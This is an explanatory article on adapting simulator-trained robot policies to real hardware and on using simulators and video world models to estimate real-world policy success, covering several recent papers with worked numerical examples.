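As and colleagues tested the idea in over 100 real-world training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. A Franka arm had to use small greyscale images to find, grasp and lift a cube. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands for speed and turning. A remote-controlled race car had to park as fast as possible.

All three policies did well in simulation but worse on real hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp or lift it, and the car overshot the parking space. A different training algorithm, PPO, produced a similar drop, so Soft Actor-Critic was probably not the cause. The drop was partly artificial for the four-legged robot, whose simulated training As and colleagues had deliberately limited to a narrower range of speeds. They did this because a policy trained on the full range walked well without any real-world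 training.

Slower policy updates made the biggest difference. Runs that updated the policy after every critic step, with the same learning rate for both, didn't improve performance on any of the three robots. Runs with one policy update per 20 critic steps and a lower policy learning rate improved it on all three. The real-robot tests changed the update frequency and learning rate together, so they don't show how much each contributed. After about ten minutes of training, including resets and data transfer, the arm succeeded almost every time. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials.

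A second measure is a warm start, in which the robot runs the unchanged simulator policy for a few episodes before learning begins. This fills the replay buffer with real data from situations the policy already handles reasonably well. In experiments by As and colleagues, the warm start was 5,000 transitions on the arm and the four-legged robot and 1,250 on the car, or only about 21 seconds of driving at 60 actions a second. Without it, performance dropped noticeably on the car and the four-legged robot, but the arm still learned successfully. Runs that used only the warm start, without slow policy updates, remained highly unstable.

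### Mixing old data with new

The third measure is to keep old data in the training batches and gradually phase it out. As and colleagues tested this in two ways, each with old data from a different source.

The main test reused data from earlier real runs. The first run on each robot used only its own data, and each later run added data from the runs before it. Each run began with batches of half old and half new data, then gradually shifted to all new data. Performance and robustness improved as more runs contributed data. This is good evidence for saving real data, but it is little evidence about the simulator, because all of the reused transitions had the right physics.

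In a separate test, As and colleagues kept the simulated data that had trained the original policy. The simulated share again started at half and fell steadily to zero, this time over five episodes. Learning was faster and more stable than without the simulated data, even with no warm start. They think this is because the critic is already accurate on simulated transitions, so including them keeps its estimates from changing too abruptly.

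It is possible to translate such a schedule into an effective prior size. For a learner that only counts outcomes, a simulated share of 40% alongside 500 real steps gives the simulator the weight of 333 real steps. If each episode has 250 steps and the share falls by ten points after each one, the simulator's weight changes as follows:

| Episode | Simulated share | Real steps so far | Simulator's weight in real steps |
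|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 40% | 500 | 333 |
| 3 | 30% | 750 | 321 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 10% | 1,250 | 139 |
| 6 | 0% | 1,500 | 0 |

For four episodes, this is close to ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior worth about 300 steps. After that, the schedule discards the prior much faster than Bayesian updating would. A neural network doesn't count outcomes, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how small a role the simulated data play after the first few minutes. The table omits the influence the simulator still has through the network's weights.

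The exact share of new data at the start seems to matter little. On the arm and the car, As and colleagues tried starting with 10% and with 90%, and both worked. A higher share led to better performance but less stable training.

### Is old data worth keeping?

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that a learner can discard its old data as soon as fine-tuning starts. They study policies that are trained on a fixed set of recordings (offline reinforcement learning) and then continue to learn in the same environment. The old data therefore have the right physics, unlike data from a simulator.

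An experiment on a simulated kitchen task shows why most methods keep the old data. Three offline algorithms improved normally when the old data stayed in the training batches. Without it, the success rates of two fell to almost zero and never recovered. The third recovered but struggled to improve beyond its starting level. All three critics fitted the new data well throughout, while their errors on the old data grew.

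Zhou and colleagues also call this a downward spiral, but in their case the critic's estimates are too low. Offline algorithms are designed to give low values to actions missing from the recordings, because those actions are untested. When the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, the target $y$ includes one of these low values, and training on it lowers the critic's estimates for the states that led there. In the experiments of As and colleagues, the critic came from a simulator without this pessimism, and its estimates were too high. The two findings are compatible, but they mean that making the critic more pessimistic could help in the second case and do harm in the first.

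Zhou and colleagues replace the old data with a warm start of 5,000 steps, followed by a fast version of Soft Actor-Critic without pessimistic updates. On simulated benchmarks, their method learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data, and usually reached higher final performance. Their method did worse when it kept the old data, which is the most direct evidence against keeping it. The paper's other comparisons are harder to interpret because the other methods also kept using pessimistic updates.

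The source and amount of warm-start data both matter. Filling the buffer with random actions hardly helped, and 5,000 of the old transitions worked less well than 5,000 new ones from the trained policy. A warm start of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability, and one of 20,000 steps slowed learning on one task.

They also tested the method on a real Franka arm that had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of training on the robot, including 11 for the warm start, it succeeded in all 20. If the training had made no difference, the chance that all seven failures would come before it is about 1 in 240. A competing method that kept the 17,000 old transitions succeeded in none of its 20 trials after 50 minutes. But it also started with an untrained policy, so its failure doesn't show that keeping the data was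 the problem.

Zhou and colleagues froze the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic kept learning, but performance still dipped once the policy began to change. This seems to contradict the advice to let the critic catch up, but the critic had probably adapted only to the frozen policy's actions and had not seen the ones the policy tried once it changed. The slow policy updates that As and colleagues use throughout training give the critic time to adapt after every change.

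Zhou and colleagues object mainly to keeping old data for the whole of training, and As and colleagues keep simulated data for only a few episodes, so they disagree less than they seem to. Keeping simulated transitions permanently is even harder to justify because their physics is wrong. If the simulated data are available, a short overlap is probably worth trying, since it takes no robot time. If they aren't, a warm start is the alternative.

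### Turning the simulator's values into a reward

These methods let real data replace everything the simulator taught, given enough time. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead keep one part of it permanently. They freeze the value function $V_{\text{sim}}$ learned in simulation and use it to reward progress. The real robot's reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ becomes

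$$\bar r(s,s') = r(s) + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until a puck reaches its target. This reward doesn't show whether a single push helped. If the current state has a simulated value of −30 and the discount factor is 0.99, a push that moves the puck to a state with a value of −28 now earns +1.28, while one that leaves the value at −30 earns −0.70. The robot gets useful feedback after a single push instead of at the end of the attempt.

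On its own, this change would not affect which policy is best, because over a long attempt the added terms cancel. Yin and colleagues also shorten the horizon, so the robot maximizes the shaped reward over only the next $H$ steps. Most of the added terms still cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on the starting state, so the robot chooses actions for their real rewards over $H$ steps plus the simulator's value for the state they lead to. With $H = 1$, it moves to the best next state according to the simulator. As $H$ grows, weight shifts slowly from the simulator's value to the real rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the simulator's value still has 96% of its weight at $H = 4$ and 37% at $H = 100$.

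The short horizon makes learning much easier because training in simulation has already established which states are worth reaching, and the robot only has to learn from real data how to reach the next one. Yin and colleagues also train a dynamics model on the real data and use it to generate extra short sequences. Such models usually fail over long sequences because their errors add up, but this is much less of a problem over one to four steps.

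### When the guidance is safe

A robot that follows a wrong value function could get stuck or head for the wrong place. Yin and colleagues prove a guarantee for value functions that are *improvable*, which means that every state offers some real action satisfying

$$r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right] \;\geq\; V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

In other words, from any state, the robot can take a step whose reward plus the simulated value of the next state is at least the simulated value of the current state.

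They illustrate this with a pendulum whose real joint has friction that the simulator lacks. If the motor adds enough torque to cancel the friction, the pendulum moves just as it did in simulation. The value function from simulation is therefore improvable even when the friction is large and the original policy would fail. This requires a motor strong enough to cancel the friction, and real motors have limited torque.

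Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and the best achievable real value of any state. Let $\alpha$ limit the error of the learned dynamics model at each step. If $V_{\text{sim}}$ is improvable and $H$ is small enough, the loss compared with the best real policy is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha H + \gamma^H\varepsilon$$

An earlier bound, which did not assume improvability, had $\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$ as its second term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 1$, that term is $99\varepsilon$, compared with $0.99\varepsilon$ in the new bound. At $H = 4$, the terms are $24\varepsilon$ and $0.96\varepsilon$. Under the new bound, the simulator's value error therefore doesn't multiply over a long task, but it can still be large. A longer horizon isn't automatically better, because the model's errors in the first term grow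 with $H$.

The condition is stricter than it looks because an improvable value function can never overestimate a state's value, which is the error policy search tends to produce. If the robot keeps taking actions that satisfy the condition, the real rewards add up to at least $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ from any starting state $s$. In the invented example, where the arm earns −1 per step, the condition fails if the real arm pushes the puck only 80% as fast as the simulated one, even though the simulated values still rank every puck position correctly.

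Subtracting a large enough constant from $V_{\text{sim}}$ makes the condition hold without changing the robot's choices. For the slow arm, the two sides of the condition differ by up to 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant has to be 100 times that, or 20. This can add 20 to $\varepsilon$, which makes the guarantee much weaker even though the robot behaves exactly as before. In practice, success depends more on whether the simulator ranks states correctly than on whether the formal condition holds.

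### Hammering, pushing and inserting

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, fitting a table leg into its hole, and pushing a puck, a towel and a squishy ball to the edge of a table. Their simulator had no soft objects, so it represented the towel and the ball as hard pucks. The nail had strong, variable friction along its shaft, and the real controller and cameras added varying delays.

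Policies moved directly from simulation did poorly on all five tasks, even when trained with domain randomization, with or without a memory of recent observations. Two methods that fitted the simulator's parameters to a small amount of real data also did poorly. Yin and colleagues conclude that the simulator had structural errors. That is obviously true of the towel. For the puck, the problem could instead be a parameter missing from the randomized ranges, such as a variable delay, since their simulated training varied only the puck's position.

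With simulation-guided fine-tuning, the arm reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at insertion within two hours, without the sharp early drop in performance. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same policies was slower and ended with lower success rates. Using the shaped reward with the original long horizon also did worse, so the short horizon is important to the method.

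Two versions of the method worked, one with $H = 1$ and the other with $H = 4$. In simulated tests, the choice of $H$ hardly affected performance at walking but made a large difference at inserting a peg into a hole. Yin and colleagues expected this, because insertion requires precise movements and small simulator errors matter more.

Some ordinary precautions also helped. In the version with $H = 1$, the robot first collected 20 attempts with the simulator policy, and training then continued with a new, randomly initialized critic alongside the frozen value function. Unlike As and colleagues, Yin and colleagues left simulated transitions out of fine-tuning because they found no benefit. One possible reason is that the frozen value function already provides the stability that simulated data would add. The method's practical drawbacks are that it needs measured object positions instead of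 raw images and that tuning it on the real robot took a lot of time.

### Relearning only the dynamics

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents SimDist, a method that keeps even more of what the robot learned in simulation. SimDist splits that knowledge into separate networks. An encoder reduces camera images and joint readings to 64 numbers. A dynamics model predicts how those numbers will change after a sequence of actions, and a reward model and a value model score the predicted states. At each step, a planner samples several hundred possible action sequences, predicts their results, and favours those with the highest total of predicted rewards and final value.

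On the real robot, SimDist freezes the encoder, the reward model and the value model, and trains only the dynamics model. The dynamics model learns to predict the next encoded state from the robot's recorded observations and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it doesn't require measuring rewards on the real robot or updating a critic, whose errors could compound during training. As the predictions improve, the same planner finds better actions.

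The frozen models have to evaluate mistakes as well as successes, because the planner considers many bad action sequences. Levy and colleagues therefore generated the simulated training data with a mix of expert policies, half-trained policies and random disturbances. For the arm, only about 36% of the actions came from the undisturbed expert. When they used only expert data in a simulated test, success fell from 90% to 10% on peg insertion and from 85% to 5% on screwing in a table leg. Using only a tenth of the mixed data reduced success by about as much.

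The method was tested on a real four-legged robot that had to cross a Teflon-covered slope with slippery feet, and thick memory foam that the simulator could not represent. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 15, before and after training on about 36 minutes of real data on the slope and 32 minutes on the foam. The comparison algorithms, IQL and RLPD, are standard ways to learn from a mixture of old and new data.

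| Method | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist before real training | 0 | 5 |
| SimDist after real training | 14 | 15 |
| Rivals' starting policy | 3 | 4 |
| IQL after real training | 0 | 6 |
| RLPD after real training | 0 | Not tested |

On the slope, both competing methods produced policies worse than the one they started from. RLPD made the robot so unstable on the foam that Levy and colleagues did not evaluate it there. All the methods used the same reward model, so better feedback does not explain SimDist's advantage.

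Real-world training reduced the dynamics model's average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019 on a slope recording that it had not trained on. The model had previously predicted that a foot would hold firm on the Teflon, but after this training it predicted the slip, and the planner took that into account.

The real arm had two tasks, inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg, with starting positions spread over either 2 or 35 centimetres. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any other method, and its lead was larger with the wider spread. This comparison is less even, because the standard reinforcement learning methods received only a success-or-failure signal, while SimDist's planner had detailed reward and value models from simulation. Simulation-guided fine-tuning, which Levy and colleagues also tried, avoided a collapse but needed much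 more data.

### Which parts transfer

The three approaches treat the products of simulation differently. The column for Yin and colleagues describes their version with $H = 1$.

| Learned in simulation | As and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Retrained | Retrained | Frozen, suggests actions to the planner |
| Value estimates | Retrained | Frozen | Frozen |
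| Dynamics model | None | Retrained | Retrained |
| Simulated transitions | Phased out or dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

All three retrain the part that links actions to their results, where physics errors do the most damage. They differ on the value estimates. Levy and colleagues argue that these only have to separate good states from bad ones, not predict the real return. For example, a peg close to its hole is better than one far away, whatever the friction. They show that the frozen value model gave rising scores to a successful insertion on the real robot and lower scores to a failed one from the same start. This compares only one pair of attempts, and the planner's success is stronger evidence.

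How well value estimates transfer also depends on the data used to train them. Zhou and colleagues found that starting from the pretrained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks, but the pretrained value function sped up learning only in some domains. It helped most in mazes, where the recorded data covered almost every location. A simulator can easily provide such coverage, which is a reason to keep the value function learned in simulation if its training data include plenty of mistakes.

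In Bayesian terms, As and colleagues use a prior that enough real data can override. Freezing $V_{\text{sim}}$ gives the simulator's ranking of states unlimited weight, because no number of real trials can change it. Learning is fast and stable as long as that ranking is right. It is not yet clear which approach is better overall, because neither Yin and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues included the recipe of As and colleagues, with its slow policy updates, in their comparisons.

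### When a frozen ranking misleads

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building over tiles or over carpet and earns −1 per step until it arrives. In the simulator, the tiles take 20 steps and the carpet takes 30. The real tiles are wet, so crossing them takes 60 steps, while the carpet still takes 30. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.)

The robot has learned the real dynamics perfectly but still uses the simulator's frozen values. It compares the two routes by adding the real rewards over the next $H$ steps to the simulated value of the state it would then be in. On the wet tiles, $H$ real steps cover only as much ground as $H/3$ simulated ones. The score for the tiles is therefore

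$$-H - \left(20 - \tfrac{H}{3}\right) = -20 - \tfrac{2H}{3}$$

and the score for the carpet is $-H - (30 - H) = -30$. The robot prefers the tiles whenever $H$ is below 15. With $H = 1$ or $H = 4$, it wastes 30 steps on every trip, and more data won't help because its dynamics model is already perfect. If both routes are ten times as long, $H$ has to exceed 150. The four-legged robot in the SimDist experiments planned 25 steps ahead, or half a second.

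The simulator overrates the tiles in this example, so $V_{\text{sim}}$ isn't improvable and the guarantee of Yin and colleagues does not ensure good results. But a frozen ranking can also lead to the wrong choice when $V_{\text{sim}}$ is improvable. Suppose the tiles really take 20 steps, as the simulator predicts, but the robot crosses the carpet in 10 steps instead of the predicted 30. The simulator then no longer overrates any state. The score for the tiles is −20 and the score for the carpet is $-30 + 2H$, so a robot with $H = 4$ still chooses the tiles and loses 10 steps per trip. This loss is consistent with the guarantee, because the simulator's value for the start of the carpet is wrong by 20.

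A critic that keeps learning would correct the first error after the robot made some slow trips over the wet tiles. It might never correct the second, because a robot that underrates the carpet may never take that route, just as it never tried the grasp. Replacing the simulator's values with real data therefore solves the problem only if the robot collects data on both routes.

Engineers could also start with a small $H$ and increase it as real data accumulate. The simulator would guide the early trials, and real rewards would gradually take over as the dynamics model became accurate enough for longer predictions. In the examples, raising $H$ from 4 to 16 corrects both choices. Engineers could also catch the error on the wet tiles more simply by comparing one predicted trip with the real one, since the simulator predicts 20 steps and the robot takes 60.

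## How can a few real trials test a simulator's predictions?

One real trip is enough to expose an error as large as the one on the wet tiles. Most errors are smaller, which makes the results of a few real trials harder to interpret. The right test also depends on whether engineers want to know how often a policy will succeed or only which of several policies will do best. A simulator can rank policies well but predict their success rates poorly.

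### Success rates and rankings

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, and used it to test policies trained on real demonstrations. The table shows how often six policies picked up a drink can, with 75 real trials each. Three are snapshots of one policy, RT-1, at different stages of training.

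| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% |

The simulated success rates are about 12 points too low on average, but the ranking is nearly right. An engineer who picked the fully trained RT-1, which ranked first in simulation, would get a success rate of 85% instead of the best available 92%.

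A common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the real and simulated rates lie on a rising straight line. Here it is 0.98. But a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted rates are accurate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Pearson correlation can also be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal policies as heavily as a swap between a good one and a bad one.

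Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. For policies $i$ and $j$ with real success rates $R_i$ and $R_j$, the violation $V_{ij}$ is $|R_i - R_j|$ if the simulator puts them in the wrong order and zero otherwise. The measure averages each policy's worst violation over all $N$ policies:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

In the table, the worst violation is 6.7 points for each of the two better RT-1 snapshots, 5.4 for RT-2-X and zero for the rest. The average is 3.1 points, usually written as 0.031.

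On a second task, moving one object near another, the measure rises to 0.111 because the simulator ranked one pair of policies in the wrong order. Octo-Base succeeded 4% of the time in simulation and the barely trained RT-1 5%, but their real success rates were 35% and 2%. An engineer who used the simulator to screen policies would have rejected Octo-Base without a real trial, as the robot rejected the underrated grasp. *AutoEval* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a policy called Open-π0 did very badly at one task in SIMPLER but often succeeded on the real robot.

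SIMPLER's policy rankings depended more on appearance and motor control than on exact physics. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated joints until recorded commands produced the recorded motion, and covered the simulated scene with real backgrounds and textures. With those adjustments in place, changing the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams or the gripper's friction eightfold left the rank violation at 0.031. These changes moved individual success rates by up to 15 percentage points but affected the policies in similar ways.

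### Tuning a simulator to predict better

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran the same navigation tests in a real room and in a 3D scan of it. They trained nine policies in the Habitat simulator, varying the sensors and the simulated motor noise. Each policy drove a small wheeled robot between five pairs of points in each of three obstacle layouts, repeating each route three times. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated tests took less than a minute.

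With the settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls in simulation, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit one.

Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of motor noise. The best setting raised the correlation for success to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. The average prediction error, calculated from the published scores for each policy, fell from 0.14 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

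The improvement is probably real, because there is a physical reason for turning sliding off. But 0.844 is probably too high an estimate of the correlation for new policies. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same real runs that they used to measure the correlation, which creates a bias much like simulation optimization bias. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 also runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best setting had no motor noise, although real motors are noisy, so the noise model was probably wrong.

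A simulator also has to match the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general simulated benchmark and results on real robots. The correlation rose to 0.895 with simulations designed to match the real tasks.

### Testing policies in generated video

Since 2025, many researchers have tested policies in video world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy acts on these generated images instead of real ones. The models learn from recordings, so engineers don't have to build 3D objects or set friction coefficients by hand.

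*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares eight policies for a two-armed robot across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The researchers also edited the starting images to add toys, change the background or replace the object the robot had to handle. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most, followed by a new background. The study used more than 1,600 real trials to check such predictions.

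Other results are similar. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble generating realistic contact with objects. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. The latter test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's actions in advance and the policies did not have to react to generated images. Physics simulators have improved too. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking trials, but its results for opening and closing tasks are less certain because they had fewer real trials.

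Video models can underestimate success rates, as the Veo model did, or overestimate them, as both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause of overestimation is that models sometimes show a grasp succeeding when it should fail. A line fitted to the results of its comparison models gives a predicted success rate of 18% when the true rate, measured in a physics simulator, is 10%, but 91% when the true rate is 90%. Because the errors vary, engineers can't apply a standard correction to every video model and have to measure the bias of their own.

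Computing shortcuts can also change the ranking of policies. When *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) limited several models to two steps of image generation, some ranked two policies in the reverse of their real order. Many projects also use another AI model to judge whether a generated video shows a success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the result then contains the judge's errors as well as the world model's.

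Noise in the real trials limits what any of these comparisons can show. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, 20 trials of each will rank them in the wrong order about one time in five and tie them about one time in ten.

### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

Suppose engineers want one policy's success rate and have time for only a few dozen real trials. A method called prediction-powered inference combines these with many simulated trials. The engineers pair each of $n$ real trials with a simulated trial under the same conditions, such as the same object in the same position. Let $y_i$ be the real result and $f_i$ the simulated one. They also simulate $N$ more conditions, with results $f_j$. The estimate is

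$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulator's average, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. If the simulator predicts 80% overall but is 15 points too high on the paired trials, the estimate is 65%.

Unlike a prior, this estimate is right on average no matter how wrong the simulator is, as long as the real trials are a random sample of the conditions the engineers care about. A bad simulator only makes the estimate noisier.

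With unlimited simulation, the first term has no sampling error, so all the noise comes from the differences. If real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{2(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Real trials alone would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the correction helps only if $r$ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the simulated results add more noise than they remove.

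A tuned version avoids this by multiplying every simulated result, in both terms, by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate ignores the simulator, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain correction. With equal variances, the best choice is $\lambda = r$, which gives a variance of

$$\frac{(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. The table shows how many real trials each version needs to match 100 real trials without a simulator.

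| Correlation | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The correlation here is across trials of a single policy, not across policies. It measures how well the simulator predicts which conditions are hard, and it can be low even when the simulator ranks policies almost perfectly. Chance also limits the correlation. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with half of the objects and 20% of the time with the other half. Even if a simulator predicted these probabilities exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.6 with the results of single real trials.

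### How many trials it saved on a real arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the plain correction to a real Franka arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The additional simulations used more than 2,100 other digital objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and aimed for a 90% confidence interval.

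One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on other objects. Each trial was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. The real scores averaged 0.246 and the paired simulated scores 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Adding that difference to the additional simulations' average of 0.174 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. The correlation between the paired scores was 0.70, and the correction reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

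These savings are smaller than the variances suggest. For the tomato policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which would halve the number of trials in the ideal case. But Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores, and these are wider than the usual approximate ones. They avoided the tuned version because its standard intervals lack this guarantee. In their tests between two simulators, the tuned version's intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as the researchers added simulated data.

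In a third test, the simulator did not help at all. Badithela and colleagues dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions, and the correlation between real and simulated scores fell from 0.59 to −0.05. The average real score was then 0.98 and the average simulated score 0.93, so the simulator was fairly accurate on average. But almost every real trial succeeded, and the simulator could not predict which few would fail. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores. A fairly accurate average was not enough here, which is the main contrast with a simulator prior, whose effective size depends on how close the simulator's average is to the truth.

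The method also depends on the choice of additional simulations. With all four positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate was therefore about 0.78, although the real score averaged 0.83. If the additional objects really are harder, 0.78 is a better estimate than 0.83 for a wide range of objects. If they score lower only because the simulator models them poorly, the estimate is too low.

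Some simple precautions raise the correlation. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in both trials of a pair. They also averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions, which removes some chance variation without using any real trials.

### The same correction during training

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the tuned correction to train a policy. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating its gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the expected return. An estimate from a few real attempts is very noisy. Their method reduces the noise in four steps:

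1. Run a few real attempts with the current policy, and record the random numbers that it used to choose its actions.
2. Repeat each attempt in the simulator from the same starting state with the same random numbers.
3. Run many more simulated attempts to find the simulator's average gradient.
4. Correct each real gradient according to how far its simulated partner was from that average.

If a real attempt's simulated partner scores well above the simulator's average, the real attempt was probably lucky too, so the method adjusts its gradient downwards. This multiplies the variance by the same factor, $1-r^2$. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) derives the same reduction for value estimates.

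The simulator removes noise from the gradient without changing its average direction, so training doesn't push the policy to exploit simulator errors. Liu and colleagues prove that their method converges to a locally optimal policy in the real system however wrong the simulator's dynamics are. The guarantees for methods such as DARC, which train directly on simulated transitions, weaken as the gap between the simulator and the real system grows. The simulator's reward can even be the exact opposite of the real one, because a correlation of −0.8 removes as much noise as one of 0.8.

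In tests on simulated robots, only this method consistently beat learning from "real" data alone when the dynamics gap was mild to moderate. DARC and a similar method sometimes did very well, but they failed much more severely when the simulated data were harmful. The main drawback of this method is that every policy update requires new real attempts, whereas a policy trained entirely in simulation needs none until deployment. The simulator must also be able to start from any state in which a real attempt began.

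### Should the next trial be simulated or real?

For estimating one policy's success rate, the formulas above give a direct answer. With $n$ real trials and $N$ additional simulated ones, the variance of the tuned estimate is approximately $\sigma^2\left[(1-r^2)/n + r^2/N\right]$. If a real trial costs $c$ times as much as a simulated one, and the cost of the paired simulations is negligible, the best ratio of simulated to real trials is

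$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,r^2}{1-r^2}}$$

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.7 and a real trial costs 30 times as much as a simulated one, the best ratio is about 5 simulated trials for each real one. With the same correlation and the time ratio from the navigation study, where a real run took at least 2,400 times as long, it is about 48. Beyond that ratio, money is better spent on real trials than on more simulation.

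Searching for the best policy is harder, because the engineers also have to choose what to test. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, model a policy's real cost as its simulated cost plus an error, with a Gaussian process for each. From these they calculate a probability distribution over which policy is best. The entropy $H$ of this distribution measures how uncertain they still are. At each step, the algorithm chooses the policy settings $\theta$ and the source $i$, simulated or real, with the highest value of

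$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta H_i(\theta)\right]}{t_i}$$

where $\Delta H_i$ is the reduction in entropy and $t_i$ is the time that the trial takes. A simulation that provides a tenth as much information as a real trial is still the better choice if it takes less than a tenth of the time. Repeated simulations reduce only the uncertainty about the simulated cost, so they become less and less informative, and eventually a real trial is worth more.

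Marco and colleagues used this to tune two settings of a controller that balances a pole on a cart. A real trial took 30 seconds and a simulation took 1. In a typical run, the algorithm first used simulations to find settings that would drop the pole, then ran its first real trial at step 10. Over ten runs, it averaged 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulations, while the same search without a simulator averaged 3.5 real trials. This reduced testing time only slightly, from 105 seconds to about 93. The larger benefit was that the final controllers were 33% better on average and always balanced the pole, whereas the search without a simulator failed to find a stable controller in 4 of 10 runs. The trial and simulation counts leave out some initial experiments that the researchers used to set up the Gaussian processes.

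Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to whole tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the usual approach, which starts in the simulator that takes the fewest resources to run and moves to more accurate ones as the learner's uncertainty falls. The method of Cutler, Walsh and How is an example. According to Marco and colleagues, it moves up once its estimates at one level are accurate enough, but does not explicitly weigh the resources that real trials take. *EMPIRIC* (2026) uses a planning agent that carries out a plan if its simulator predicts a high enough chance of success, and can otherwise run a real experiment to learn more about the simulator's parameters.

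### Failures and conditions that the tests miss

Suppose a policy breaks the gripper once in 500 real attempts, but never in simulation. There is an 89% chance that 60 paired trials will include no breakage. If every pair agrees, the measured correction and its variance are both zero, so a standard confidence interval shrinks to almost nothing. The intervals of Badithela and colleagues avoid this because they allow for results that have not yet occurred. But 60 real trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, and no method can lower that limit much. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 real trials without a failure.

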